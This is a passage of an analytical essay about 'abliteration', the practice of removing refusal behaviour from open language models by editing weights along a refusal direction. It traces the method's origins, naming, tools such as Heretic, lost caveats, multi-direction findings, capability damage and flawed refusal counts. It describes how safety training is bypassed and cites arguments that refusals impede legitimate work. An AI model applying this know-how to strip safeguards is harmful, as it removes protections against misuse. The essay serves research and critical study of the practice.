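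In the comments under the original post, one reader was "pretty skeptical" that anyone would end up using the technique after carefully tuning a fine-tuning setup and comparing the two. Someone replied that fine-tuning can be painful and expensive, and asked for evidence that fine-tuning was better than the edit, or than the two combined. One of the post's authors conceded that the edit might be a bit worse, but tentatively argued that it would be the better choice where memory or computing power was scarce. Fine-tuning has to work backwards through the network to calculate how each weight should change, while holding many intermediate results in memory, whereas finding the refusal direction only requires running the model forwards.

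Neel Nanda, who supervised the project, had originally thought that anyone who cared about removing refusals would simply fine-tune. In a later comment on Arditi and colleagues' post, Nanda wrote: "I was wrong on that one—there was real demand!" Nanda guessed that people took up the method because it was easier and cheaper than fine-tuning and because others had made good libraries and tutorials for it, and thought this mattered most to people with few resources.

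The evidence for "cheaper" is weak. *Badllama 3* (Volkov, 2024), which came out two weeks after Arditi and colleagues' paper, compared two kinds of fine-tuning with orthogonalization. Volkov removed the safety training from Llama 3 8B in one minute and from the 70B version in 30 minutes on a single GPU, so fine-tuning took minutes and cost cents. Heretic takes 45 minutes for a model similar in size to the 8B, which is slower even allowing for differences in hardware. Labonne also had to repair his edited model by training it further on six professional GPUs for nearly seven hours, which recovered most of the lost performance but not the score on school mathematics. If that training counts as part of the method, orthogonalization was more expensive than fine-tuning.

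The evidence better supports "easier." Fine-tuning requires example answers and several decisions about how to train on them, and a beginner can damage the model by getting any of these wrong. alexdzm, a blogger experimenting with Llama 3 shortly after its release, noted that two fine-tuning methods worked with fewer than 20,000 question-and-answer pairs and one GPU, but found orthogonalization "much more impressive" because it required no fine-tuning. The 10a Labs figures also support it, since people who edited weights through TransformerLens went on to make more models than people who fine-tuned, even without using Heretic.

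A little evidence also suggests that the edit did less damage than fine-tuning. wassname measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts ordinary text better. The original Llama 3 8B scored 7.56, wassname's edited version 9.09, and Dolphin, a fine-tuned uncensored version, 9.93. The comparison is rough because Dolphin's training had changed much more than its refusals, and its file was stored at slightly lower precision. Still, the result favored the edit for a hobbyist who liked Llama 3 and only wanted fewer refusals.

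The sceptical reader may have been right about what a skilled person would choose after trying everything. But most hobbyists were never going to run that comparison. They could find a tutorial and a library for the edit within seven weeks of the post, and Nanda's point about libraries and tutorials probably explains more of the uptake than the price of computing.

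## How the names changed and what changed with them

By June 2024, FailSpy (in model releases) and Labonne (in a tutorial) were calling weight orthogonalization "abliteration", the name most people now know it by. The new name made edited models easier to find. It also came with a different idea of what the edit was for, and people eventually applied it to methods that have little in common with the original.

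### From "orthogonalized" to "abliterated"

In the first weeks, hobbyists used several names. hjhj3168 kept the researchers' word and published an "orthogonalized" Llama 3. The uploader of *Llama 3 70B Instruct no refusal* described the method as "orthogonal feature ablation" but named the model after the result they hoped for, while warning that it was untested and might still refuse some instructions. The LessWrong author who applied the edit to an agent in May called it "refusal-vector ablation", and a later paper, *Applying Refusal-Vector Ablation to Llama 3.1 70b Agents*, used the same name.

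Ablation is a common research term for removing part of a system, often to see what changes. FailSpy blended it with "obliterated" to make "abliterated". The *Llama-3-70B-Instruct-abliterated Model Card* has the new word in its title, but its text still describes "orthogonalized" weights. FailSpy explained the blend on the card for a later version, which another account, Iambackup, re-uploaded as *Meta Llama 3 8B Instruct abliterated v3*. FailSpy called it "a fun play-on-words", made up "particularly to differentiate the model from 'uncensored' fine-tunes".

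The distinction had a technical basis, because further training can change an uncensored fine-tune's style and knowledge as well as its refusals. FailSpy wanted a word for a model that behaved like the original except in its refusals. But FailSpy also called the model "uncensored in the purest form I can manage" on the same card, so the two words overlapped from early on. FailSpy had also released the previous version under Cognitive Computations, a group founded by Eric Hartford and known for uncensored fine-tunes.

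The new word made the edited models easier to find. "Ablation" appears in many machine-learning papers that have nothing to do with refusals, and "orthogonalization" is a general mathematical term, so neither works well as a search term. "Abliterated" had no other meaning, so Neel Nanda could use names alone to estimate, in a later comment on Arditi and colleagues' post, that there were about 5,000 such models.

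But the word "abliteration" also tied a general method to a single use. FailSpy explained in the model card that the same calculation, run on different prompts, could add or remove other behaviours, such as those a person would otherwise request in a system prompt. Labonne gave the example of MopeyMule, a FailSpy model with a melancholic conversational style, and described abliteration as "a form of fine-tuning without retraining". Few people use the word that broadly now, and on most models that carry it, it means fewer refusals.

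### How the word came to cover other methods

The method behind the name "abliterated" soon began to change. According to pages on the model-hosting site Featherless, FailSpy published *failspy/llama-3-70B-Instruct-abliterated* (2024) on 7 May and *failspy/Meta-Llama-3-70B-Instruct-abliterated-v3.5* (2024) three weeks later, on 28 May. The later version modifies only one layer, so it falls outside the researchers' equivalence proof, which assumes an edit to every matrix that writes to the residual stream.

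Other hobbyists changed the refusal direction itself. *Projected Abliteration* proposes taking one component out of the direction before editing the model, because removing that component from the model could damage the model for no benefit. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* lists further variants that remove several directions at once.

The same paper also tests Arbitrary-Rank Ablation, a method that doesn't use a refusal direction. For each matrix it targets, the program searches for a change that makes the outputs on harmful prompts resemble those on harmless prompts, while keeping the outputs on harmless prompts as they were. The paper counts this as abliteration because it defines the word as a weight edit that removes refusals without fine-tuning. Under that definition, the word no longer refers to a particular mathematical method.

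"Heretic" has become ambiguous in a similar way. It is the name of Weidmann's program, but it also appears in model names. 10a Labs found the company Venice.ai selling access to a model called GLM 4.7 Flash Heretic. Earlier versions of the program removed directions, whereas Heretic 2.0 uses Arbitrary-Rank Ablation by default. Someone who sees "heretic" in a model's name therefore can't tell how its maker edited it without knowing the program's version and settings.

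Some models are labelled "obliterated", and one toolkit is called OBLITERATUS. The word keeps the half of FailSpy's blend that suggests thoroughness and drops the half that refers to a technique. *Gemma4 e4b abliterlitics*, a comparison of edited versions of a Google model, also includes a version called Apostate. Like "heretic", that name implies that the developer's rules are an orthodoxy to reject.

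*Gemma 4 12B Unified* compares twelve edited versions of another Google model and shows that their names are a poor guide to how much the editing damaged them. One version, which its maker labelled "abliterated-uncensored" while keeping the method private, was badly damaged. It lost 22.4 percentage points on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, and its KL divergence from the original was 2.279. A version with a similar name, "abliterix", stayed close to the original, with a divergence of 0.090 and a loss of about a point at most on the same test.

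### From jailbreak to censorship

Arditi and colleagues wrote that the edit "effectively jailbreaks the model" and shows how fragile safety training is. They hoped the result would inform decisions about releasing the weights of more powerful models and encourage sturdier training methods.

Labonne's tutorial describes Llama 3's chat models as "heavily censored" and offers a way to "uncensor any LLM". The full title of Weidmann's program is *Heretic: Fully automatic censorship removal for language models*. The hobbyists described a restriction that the user could lift, whereas the researchers described a protection that failed. But Labonne also called refusals "crucial for preventing misuse" and repeated the point about fragility.

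Hobbyists used this vocabulary before they had the edit. In a 2023 essay, *Uncensored Models*, Hartford explained that many open models had learned from ChatGPT's answers and so had picked up OpenAI's choices about what to refuse. Makers of uncensored models therefore deleted refusals from the training data. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) names one of Hartford's 2023 models, WizardLM-7B-Uncensored, as a prominent example.

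Hartford accepted that refusals made sense for a public chat service but gave several reasons for having models without them. People in different cultures and political groups should be able to choose a model that suits them, instead of inheriting one company's values. Refusals also got in the way of legitimate work, such as writing fiction about violent people. Hartford thought that a computer's owner should decide what it does, and that a model without built-in refusals was a better starting point for anyone who wanted to add their own rules. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* similarly argues that refusals impede research such as cognitive modelling, security testing and studies of bias.

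These are reasons for wanting control over a model, and they don't depend on the word "censorship". That word has close to its ordinary meaning for llm-abliteration, a tool that began as a way to remove censorship from Chinese models, whose developers work under state restrictions on political speech. It fits less well when a company trains its own product not to explain how to build a bomb. "Jailbreak" is loaded too, because it implies that the refusal should have held, even when the request was innocuous. A single edit can remove all of these refusals, so either word describes only part of what the edit does.

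### Steering vectors and control vectors

The refusal direction belongs to an older family of methods that has also had several names. In 2023, Turner and colleagues described activation addition. They ran a model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", subtracted one set of internal activations from the other, and added a multiple of the difference to the model's activations as it wrote. Researchers called this difference a steering vector.

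That October, Andy Zou, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published a paper that used the term "representation engineering" for both reading concepts such as honesty from a model's activations and changing them. Nina Rimsky and colleagues then introduced contrastive activation addition, which averages the difference in activations over many pairs of examples. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* groups both with Arditi and colleagues' work as related ways of finding and using directions.

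Theia Vogel brought the idea to hobbyists in January 2024 with a Python library called repeng, a contraction of "representation engineering". Vogel called the vectors control vectors and showed how to use them to make a model sound more honest, lazier or as if it were on drugs. Here too, a method that researchers had presented as a route to transparency and safety became a way to customise a model. But less was lost in this change of name, because the library's name refers to the research and "control vector" describes the mechanism about as well as "steering vector" does.

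The different names can still hide how closely the methods are related. Someone who learned about abliteration from a model card might not realise that control vectors also start from directions in a model's activations. Nanda often meets people who wrongly believe that the refusal paper introduced steering vectors.

### The citation dispute of April 2024

Almost as soon as the forum post appeared, Hendrycks posted a comment in which Zou argued that the representation engineering paper already contained the result. The post had no related-work section at that point. Arditi took the comment as a serious allegation of duplicate work and disputed it (*All of Andy Arditi's Comments + Replies*).

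Zou's case had three technical parts:

- The earlier paper had already strengthened refusal by changing a model's activations along a direction, which is half of what the post reported.
- A demo in the paper's GitHub repository had bypassed refusal by adding the same direction with a minus sign.
- Removing a direction is one instance of the more general operation of adding a multiple of it, with a particular coefficient.

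The last point is algebraically correct. If h is the model's activation and r̂ the direction, removing the component along r̂ is the same as adding αr̂ with α = −r̂ᵀh. But α has to be recalculated for every activation, whereas steering typically adds a fixed amount. Removal therefore barely affects harmless prompts. Arditi thought this was one reason it worked so much better. Hendrycks answered that Zou's team had tried removal, had not found it worth the complication, and would welcome results showing a strong improvement.

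On 28 April, Arditi and colleagues added a section on related work. They acknowledged that their experiments on inducing refusal overlapped significantly with those of Zou and colleagues, who had raised the refusal rate of the model Vicuna 13B on harmless prompts by 8 percentage points. They also said that the earlier paper reported no results on bypassing refusal. The directions in that paper did not predict refusal, because they still identified harmful requests accurately when a jailbreak suffix had stopped the model from refusing them. Rimsky and colleagues had found that steering changed a model's choices in multiple-choice tests but did not effectively bypass refusals in open-ended answers. Rimsky later became a co-author of the refusal paper.

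The different names made the overlap harder to see. Both teams compared harmful instructions with harmless ones, but Zou and colleagues called the result a harmfulness direction, while Arditi and colleagues called theirs a refusal direction, though they warned in their post that the vector might represent harm.

Zou wrote that knowingly omitting the most closely related experiments generally counts as plagiarism or citation misconduct, though the norms for a blog post are weaker. Readers voted the comment down to −18, which Hendrycks called retaliation. The dispute ended within days. Nanda publicly agreed that the earlier work was highly relevant and promised to cite it, and Hendrycks wrote that fair coverage would settle the matter. On 30 April, Arditi called the request for a citation "highly reasonable" and said the omission was the team's own fault.

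Zou was right that the post needed the citation, and the demo shows that bypassing refusal with a direction was not entirely new. Arditi and colleagues still contributed substantially by systematically testing the removal of a single direction across several model families and turning it into a permanent edit to the weights. Zou's technical points concerned changes to a running model, while hobbyists mostly adopted the weight edit.

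### Misplaced credit

Outside research, credit sometimes moved from the people who found the method to the person who named it. In its documentation, one company that sells access to abliterated models credits FailSpy with publishing the technique in 2024 and describes the paper by Arditi and colleagues as research that FailSpy built on. The company also derives the name from "ablation" and "refusal", leaving out "obliterated".

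FailSpy's model cards credit the forum post for the method and urge people to read it. It is still easy to credit FailSpy with the method, because FailSpy invented the word "abliteration" and anyone who looks for its origin will arrive at FailSpy's models.

Nanda, a researcher close to the original work, also described abliteration inexactly, as a variant of the team's technique with extra preference training. In preference training, a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. FailSpy's cards describe only the weight edit. Labonne did use preference training, but as a separate step to repair a damaged model. Nanda may have taken the best-known tutorial as the definition.

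### Searching for the models and counting them

No single search term finds every altered model. 10a Labs searched Hugging Face with 43 terms that strongly suggested an uncensored model and 12 more whose meaning depended on context, including Chinese and Japanese ones. The team also checked everything published by 15 prolific producers. This produced 17,727 candidates, of which 30.3% were false positives. Among the original uncensored models, 17% were recognisable as abliterated but had no indication of which tool their makers had used.

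Lin and colleagues used 15 terms related to censorship and 41 model names, and then followed links between models and their training data. The links help when a model's name doesn't show how it was trained. Nous-Capybara-7B-V1.9, for example, was trained on three datasets from which alignment content had been deliberately removed.

The choice of term also affects how many models are counted. Lin and colleagues identified 11,598 uncensored models, using the term for any model without proper safeguards. Their most-downloaded example, Mistral-7B-v0.1, has more than 19 million downloads and never had safeguards to remove. 10a Labs' count of 3,471 originals covers only models that someone had deliberately altered, and it rises to 12,360 repositories when copies, merges and datasets are included. One online catalogue lists more than 15,000 "abliterated" models, including custom fine-tunes, which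 FailSpy had wanted the word to exclude. If these counts were arranged by date, the apparent growth would come partly from the different definitions.

### The hobbyist name in academic papers

The word "abliteration" entered research papers about a year after FailSpy coined it. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) refer to "a recent attack, termed abliteration" and credit Arditi and colleagues with the method. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* followed in December 2025, and one of the tools it tests is named "FailSpy". *INSEP* (2026) also uses the word in its title. Using the popular name helps researchers reach the people who make and use abliterated models, and it makes clear which practice a defence is meant to stop.

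Reusing a name can also make a defence sound broader than it is. Abu Shairah and colleagues trained three small models to give longer refusals, with an overview of the topic and an ethical explanation, to spread the refusal signal over more than one direction. They then removed a single direction and asked 550 harmful questions. After the edit, the ordinary versions refused 14–21% of them, while the trained versions refused 91–97%. In 2025, that was a test against abliteration as most people understood it. The test didn't cover Arbitrary-Rank Ablation, which now goes by the same name and doesn't look for a direction. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* warns that defences designed to hide or spread out the direction may lose their value if people stop relying on that direction to remove refusals.

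## Which caveats were lost and what later tests found

People who later described weight orthogonalization repeated some of the caveats Arditi and colleagues had given and left out others. The table compares the forum post and the paper, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, with four hobbyist and commercial descriptions: hjhj3168's card for an early edited Llama 3, FailSpy's *Llama-3-8B-Instruct-abliterated Model Card*, Labonne's tutorial, and the documentation of a company that sells access to abliterated models. "Added" marks a warning that was not in the forum post.

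| Limit | Forum post | Paper | hjhj3168's card | FailSpy's card | Labonne's tutorial | Company's documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The direction may represent something other than refusal | Stated | Stated | Gone | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| The result may not hold for other models | Stated | Stated | Gone | Gone | Gone: "any LLM" | Gone |
| A better way to find the direction may exist | Stated | Stated | Gone | Kept | Weakened: try other layers or prompts if none works | Gone |
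| How refusal works is partly unexplained | Stated | Stated | Gone | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| The edit may have side effects | Not stated | Stated: they are hard to measure | Not stated | Added: possible quirks, little testing | Added: lower scores on every benchmark | Gone |
| Some refusals remain | Visible in the results | Visible in the results | Gone | Kept | Gone: "all types of prompts" | Weakened: "fewer refusals", but also "the model just answers" |

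The whole text of hjhj3168's card is "for research purposes only". This restricts how people should use the model but gives no information about whether the edit worked or what side effects it had. FailSpy told readers much more, warning that the model might still refuse, misunderstand a request or lecture the user. FailSpy also admitted not having tested it extensively, asked users to report quirks, and called the edit "the most primitive way to use ablation". The missing caveat about other models matters less here, because the card covers only one model.

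wassname also warned readers that the edit raised perplexity. The rise was about 20% in compressed files but about 5% in the original file format, and wassname said that the question needed more investigation.

Labonne's tutorial is the most mixed of the four. In the title, Labonne presents the method as working on any model, and in the introduction says that the edited model will respond to everything, but later reports that the edit lowered every benchmark score. Labonne ends by recommending the repaired model as an improvement on Llama 3 8B. Someone who read only the title and introduction would come away with a stronger claim than Labonne's results support.

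FailSpy and Labonne wrote before the paper came out, so they could not have repeated limits that appear only there. The company could have, since its documentation links to the paper. The documentation describes the edit as "minimal, surgical, no retraining", and lists lost capability as a drawback of fine-tuning but not of abliteration. Arditi and colleagues use "surgically" and "minimal" in the same way in their abstract, so the company may have taken its description from there without reading the limitations.

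### One direction or several

Arditi and colleagues' experiments left open whether a model has only one refusal direction. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger and colleagues investigated this by searching for whole regions of directions that control refusal. Each region is a cone, made of every combination

v = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₖbₖ, with every λ at least 0,

where the vectors b₁ to bₖ are at right angles to one another. With two such vectors, the cone is the wedge between them. The team used an optimiser to find cones of increasing dimension, drew 256 directions from each, and measured how often a model complied with harmful requests after they removed each direction. They found working cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families.

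A model therefore has infinitely many directions that control refusal, and the difference of means finds one of them. This refutes the claim that the direction is unique, but it supports the claim hobbyists relied on, that removing one direction can be enough to stop refusals. It also suggests that the directions are not simply backups for one another. If they were, the model could still refuse after one was removed.

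Arditi and colleagues' experiments used harmful requests, but models also decline requests that lack necessary information or ask for something the model cannot do. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues built eleven sets of prompts covering such cases as well as several kinds of harm. They calculated a direction for each set in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, then compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors pointing the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Most pairs scored between 0.4 and 0.6, and several were close to 0.

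Adding any of the eleven directions had about the same effect on how often a model refused, and increased refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. The wording of the refusals varied more with the direction added. Some directions produced moral objections, while others produced expressions of confusion or statements that the model had no body.

When the team removed the direction for general safety requests, the models nearly stopped refusing on safety grounds but still declined roughly 30–50% of the requests that were incomplete, ambiguous or beyond their abilities. This is good for people who use edited models, because a model that can't open a file should report that.

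The team also removed each direction in turn and tested the models on one pool of prompts that the unedited models had refused. They then tried a single direction calculated from a mixture of all eleven sets. These are the shares of prompts that the models stopped refusing:

| Direction removed | Qwen 7B Chat | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| From general safety requests | 12.5% | 14.1% | 1.8% |
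| From harmless requests that sound harmful | 73.5% | 32.9% | 4.0% |
| From a mixture of all eleven sets | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

The exact percentages deserve caution because the low figures in the first row are hard to reconcile with the other test, where the same direction had a near-total effect on safety refusals. But the contrast with the last row is large enough to matter. The mixed direction is still a single vector, and removing it eliminated most refusals in all three models. What a hobbyist's edit removes therefore depends heavily on the prompts used to calculate the direction, and model cards that mention only "the refusal direction" leave that out.

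Joad and colleagues explain the pattern with sparse autoencoders, networks that split a model's internal signals into many more interpretable features. Different kinds of refusal shared a core set of features, and each also had its own, such as one for terse replies of "I don't understand". The shared core would explain why one vector can control refusal so broadly even though the separate directions point different ways. The team does not claim this holds for much larger models.

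### Harmfulness, refusal and over-refusal

The researchers' warning that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" also led to useful experiments. *Minionese* describes 2025 work in which Zhao and colleagues found a harmfulness direction at the end of the user's instruction and a refusal direction in the markers that follow it. Changing each one had a different effect. Some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal while the model still internally represented the request as harmful.

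Hobbyists saw something similar in finished models. *Projected Abliteration* reported that an edited Gemma 3 complied with harmful prompts but still added disclaimers and showed awareness of the harm. When asked about insider trading, wassname's model called it illegal and unethical before starting to answer. These observations are informal, and a model can produce a stock warning without assessing the request. Still, they are evidence that the edit can leave at least some of a model's knowledge of harm in place.

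Many people who want these models complain about over-refusal, in which a model refuses a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that a one-direction edit suits that problem. It found that accounting for 80% of the variation in a model's internal signals took substantially more independent directions for refusals of harmless requests than for refusals of harmful ones. A single direction may therefore miss much of what distinguishes over-refusals.

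Variation is only indirect evidence, however, because some of it may not affect the answer. Joad and colleagues measured behaviour, which is better evidence of whether the edit can stop over-refusal. In their test, removing the safety direction brought refusals of harmless prompts close to zero. A hobbyist who uses the edit for this purpose also removes most refusals of harmful requests.

### Smaller, newer and reasoning models

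One LessWrong member repeated the 2024 experiment on seven small models, using an AI judge to score each answer for compliance. Removing one direction gave scores of about 96% for Qwen3-1.7B, 90% for Qwen-1.8B-Chat and Gemma 2B, and 80% for Llama 3.1 8B. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini reached only about 39%. The smallest Llama 3.2 models did worse still, even when the experimenter removed several directions at once and used a larger set of 500 harmful prompts:

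| Directions removed | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 26% |
| 3 | 37% | 34% |
| 5 | 30% | 37% |

The experimenter concluded that some models spread refusal over several directions. That may be right, but how the experimenter found the directions could partly explain the result. The experimenter always recorded the signals at the last position in the prompt, but Arditi and colleagues had noted in their post that other positions worked better for some models. Arditi also called choosing the direction the "most finicky part" of the method. Labonne's tutorial uses the last position too, so readers who applied it to a model that works better with another position could have had similar trouble, despite the promise in its title.

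Software also limited how far "any LLM" was true. In *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, Richard Young tried to run four tools on sixteen models. Heretic worked on all sixteen, llm-abliteration on eleven, ErisForge on nine and FailSpy's library on five. FailSpy's library depends on TransformerLens, which supported only some of the models, and Labonne's code has the same dependency. These failures don't show whether the models have a refusal direction, but for a beginner with an unsupported model, they would have been hard to distinguish from a failure of the method itself.

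By late 2025, some hobbyists believed that newer models were harder to edit. In a comment on *Projected Abliteration*, the developer of another tool cited Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi 4 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS as examples, and guessed that newer models pack more into their weights, so a crude edit does more damage. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* tested part of this belief in November 2026 by editing recent models and their predecessors with Heretic.

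After edits that removed directions, the newer OLMo model kept much more of its refusals than its predecessor. The newer Qwen, Gemma and small models kept somewhat more, and Mistral Small showed no increase. With Arbitrary-Rank Ablation, the newer Gemma kept less than its predecessor. Only OLMo's increase after the direction-removing edits was clearly larger than the variation expected between repeated runs. The results support the researchers' caution about assuming that the edit will work on a new model, but they do not show a general trend towards resistance.

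Arditi and colleagues tested thirteen models, but no reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) compares a refusal direction taken from the end of the prompt with one taken from the written reasoning. The two were generally not very similar, which suggests that several directions contribute to the decision to refuse. An edit based only on the prompt could miss a refusal that the model reaches while reasoning.

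### The cost to other abilities

A reader of the 2024 post asked for benchmark scores before and after the edit, arguing that a few good examples could easily mislead people. Arditi agreed and said the team planned to include such tests in the paper. The reader then ran a quick check on Llama 3 and found, surprisingly, that the edited model had lower perplexity than the original, 9.2 against 9.8. But the reader pointed out that the original model's file was more heavily compressed, which could explain the difference. Many hobbyist comparisons have the same weakness, because people test whichever files they already have.

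The strongest evidence that the edit does little harm to a model's general abilities comes from exam-style questions. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) reports MMLU scores for six models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers also removed a random direction from each model as a control.

| Model | Original score | Change without the refusal direction | Change without a random direction |
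|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.7 | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 69.4 | +0.7 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3 14B | 64.8 | +0.4 | −0.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 71.2 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | 74.7 | −2.1 | +0.1 |

Four of the six scores rose slightly, and the largest change was a fall of 2.1 points. With 1,000 questions, a score near 75% has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so even that fall could be due to chance. But MMLU only requires the model to choose a letter, so the scores don't measure whether it can still carry out a long calculation.

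Young included such a test in his comparison of tools. The sixteen models in that study are easy to mistake for the sample behind its findings on damage, but Young had benchmark scores from before and after the edit for only three. These are their scores on GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems:

| Model | Original | Heretic | llm-abliteration | ErisForge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 44.58 | 40.11 | 43.59 | 44.35 |
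| Mistral 7B | 48.52 | 48.37 | 47.61 | 48.29 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 70.89 | 52.08 | 72.40 | 70.51 |

Young reports changes ranging from +1.51 to −18.81 points. Both extremes come from Yi, edited with different tools. The standard error of a single score is about 1.3 points, so the apparent gain is probably noise, but the loss is far too large to be. The loss also pulls Heretic's average change down to −7.81 points, from −2.31 without Yi.

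Young suggests that refusal and mathematics may share some circuits. But the other two tools edited the same model without a clear loss, which counts against this explanation unless they also removed fewer refusals. Young's main results cannot rule that out because they give refusal counts only for Heretic. A tool that changed nothing would score perfectly for preserving abilities, and Young recommends that future studies compare tools at the same refusal rate.

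The measure Heretic uses to evaluate its edits may explain more. Heretic is designed to keep the KL divergence on harmless prompts low, but in Young's tests that number covered only the first token of each answer. A mathematics problem takes many steps, and an early mistake can make the later steps wrong. Across the three models, the divergence predicted the damage poorly. DeepSeek had the lowest divergence (0.043) but lost 4.47 points, while Mistral had the highest (0.317) and lost almost nothing.

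The scoring could also have exaggerated Yi's loss. Young's version of GSM8K accepts answers only in a particular format, so an edit that changed how Yi presented its answers would lower the score even if the arithmetic was right. Young also ran each tool only once per model, with its recommended settings. Heretic's search can produce different results each time, so another run might have given Yi a much higher score or Mistral a lower one.

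Other results also suggest that multi-step reasoning is the ability most easily damaged. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, four edited reasoning models generally did worse than the originals on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and difficult reasoning puzzles. Labonne's repair training also failed to restore the GSM8K score. But Arditi and colleagues saw almost no change on that test, so the damage to mathematics is not inevitable and seems to depend on the model and on how carefully the edit is chosen.

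Young did not use TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats falsehoods. All thirteen models in the 2024 paper lost points on that benchmark, the most consistent side effect the researchers found. A model card that reports only MMLU and GSM8K scores does not show whether the model has this side effect.

### What a refusal count measures

Tool developers and uploaders usually count a model's remaining refusals by searching its answers to a fixed set of harmful prompts for stock phrases. Young's list included words such as "illegal" and "unethical", so an answer that gave a warning and then complied could count as a refusal.

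Young checked this on 900 answers with a separate classifier. Phrase matching counted 72.2% as non-refusals, while the classifier counted 95.7%. Most of the disagreement came from answers with disclaimers. On this evidence, the edits had removed many more refusals than the phrase counts suggested. Heretic's results in the study ranged from 2 refusals per hundred prompts for Zephyr 7B, which had little safety training, to 54 for StableLM 2 12B. Some of the difference between models may reflect how often they moralise.

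*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* found that Heretic's phrase count was about right on average but off by several percentage points for individual models, which matters when choosing between two edited models with similar counts. Sampling adds more uncertainty. For Zephyr, with 2 refusals in 100 prompts, Young's 95% confidence interval for the share of prompts answered ran from 93.0% to 99.4%.

Miscounting could also make an edit more damaging. If a tool counts disclaimers as refusals, its search may keep strengthening the edit after the model has already begun to comply. The model would then give fewer warnings and might be less capable, with little or no gain in compliance. None of these studies tested this, but running the same search with a better classifier would be a simple check.

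Even a perfect refusal count doesn't measure whether the answers are any good, because a model that replies with confident nonsense has not refused. Young acknowledges this by calling his own figures coarse proxies for refusal suppression. The same gap between compliance and useful help affects research on jailbreak prompts. If a model is listed on its card as answering 97 out of 100 harmful prompts, that figure describes its willingness to answer, but readers can easily mistake it for a measure of what the model can do.

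### How qualifiers disappear

Abliterated models are part of a wider pattern on Hugging Face, where derived models tend to have shorter model cards than the originals. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) traced which of 1.86 million models were derived from others. Where both models had a card, the derived model's was about 5,000 characters shorter, or roughly half the length. About 30% of derived models had cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". Such phrases appeared in the cards of fine-tunes and adapters (small add-ons to a model's weights), but not in those of merges or quantized copies, so they probably came from training software.

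A card's length is only a rough measure of how many caveats it contains. An original card may be long because it includes benchmark tables and code examples, and a short card can link to the original. The study did not count caveats, but it found that uploaders generally write new, shorter cards instead of extending the old ones, and caveats can be lost in that rewriting.

Models can also lose their licence conditions when people adapt and share them. Laufer and colleagues compared 320,065 pairs of original and derived models and found that the licence differed in 15%, mostly changing from restrictive towards permissive. Google's Gemma licence, for example, requires anyone who passes on a derived model to include the same agreement. Derived Gemma models with a different licence most often had Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which has Gemma's restrictions on use. If uploaders drop conditions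 that a company could enforce in court, it is not surprising that they also drop a researcher's doubts about what a vector represents.

AI-written summaries can also drop qualifiers. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Most of the models stated findings more broadly than the original texts did, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. In a direct comparison, the odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in AI summaries as in summaries written by people. The models tested are now old and the study did not cover abliteration, but it is relevant to anyone who learns about the method from a chatbot.

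Researchers also leave out qualifiers, sometimes within a single paper. Young lists the limits of his study at length, including single runs and missing baselines. In his discussion of ethics, however, he writes that safety training "can be surgically removed with minimal capability impact", although one model in the same paper lost more than a quarter of its mathematics score. Like the abstract of the 2024 paper, this sentence is a short claim that readers can repeat without seeing the evidence against it, which is in a table elsewhere.

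### Hobbyists who measured the damage

Some hobbyists kept the caveats. *Projected Abliteration*, a community article on Hugging Face from October 2025, cites Arditi and colleagues' paper, the performance drop that Labonne reported, and Zhao and colleagues' work on harmfulness. Its author disputes the single-direction account and argues that the usual edit disturbs how a model handles harmless requests. The author also reports that this edit left Gemma 3 12B unable to write grammatical sentences until they changed how they processed the measurements. Several hobbyists have refined the method to reduce such damage.

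The tool developer who commented on newer models tried the article's proposal and found that it gave slightly worse scores, but added that this did not make the idea wrong in general. The developer also questioned the theory behind it, arguing that training pairs harmless requests with helpful answers and harmful requests with refusals, so nothing obvious would teach a model the difference between refusing and failing to comply. The author replied that the concern was about harmless prompts, where the edit might make a model too compliant and more likely to invent things.

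The exchange did not settle the question. The article's results section states that the edited model answered harmful test prompts, but does not give the number of prompts or any benchmark scores. Its author later posted leaderboard results in the comments. The developer's test was not a direct replication because it used a different tool with its own scoring. Still, a reader of that page would learn that the edit can damage a model, that people disagree about why, and which papers to consult.

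## Model merging: from weight averaging to hobbyist recipes

Model merging, which combines the weights of several trained models into one, spread from research papers to hobbyists through an easy-to-use tool, as abliteration did. But most hobbyists merged models to improve them, and merges that lost their refusals often did so by accident. The two practices also overlap. The model Labonne edited in the abliteration tutorial was itself a merge, and 10a Labs counted 547 merges among the uncensored models on Hugging Face.

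### Averaging models with a shared starting point

Developers often fine-tune the same model many times with different training settings, keep the best version and discard the rest. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, averaged the versions instead:

θ_soup = (θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θₖ) / k

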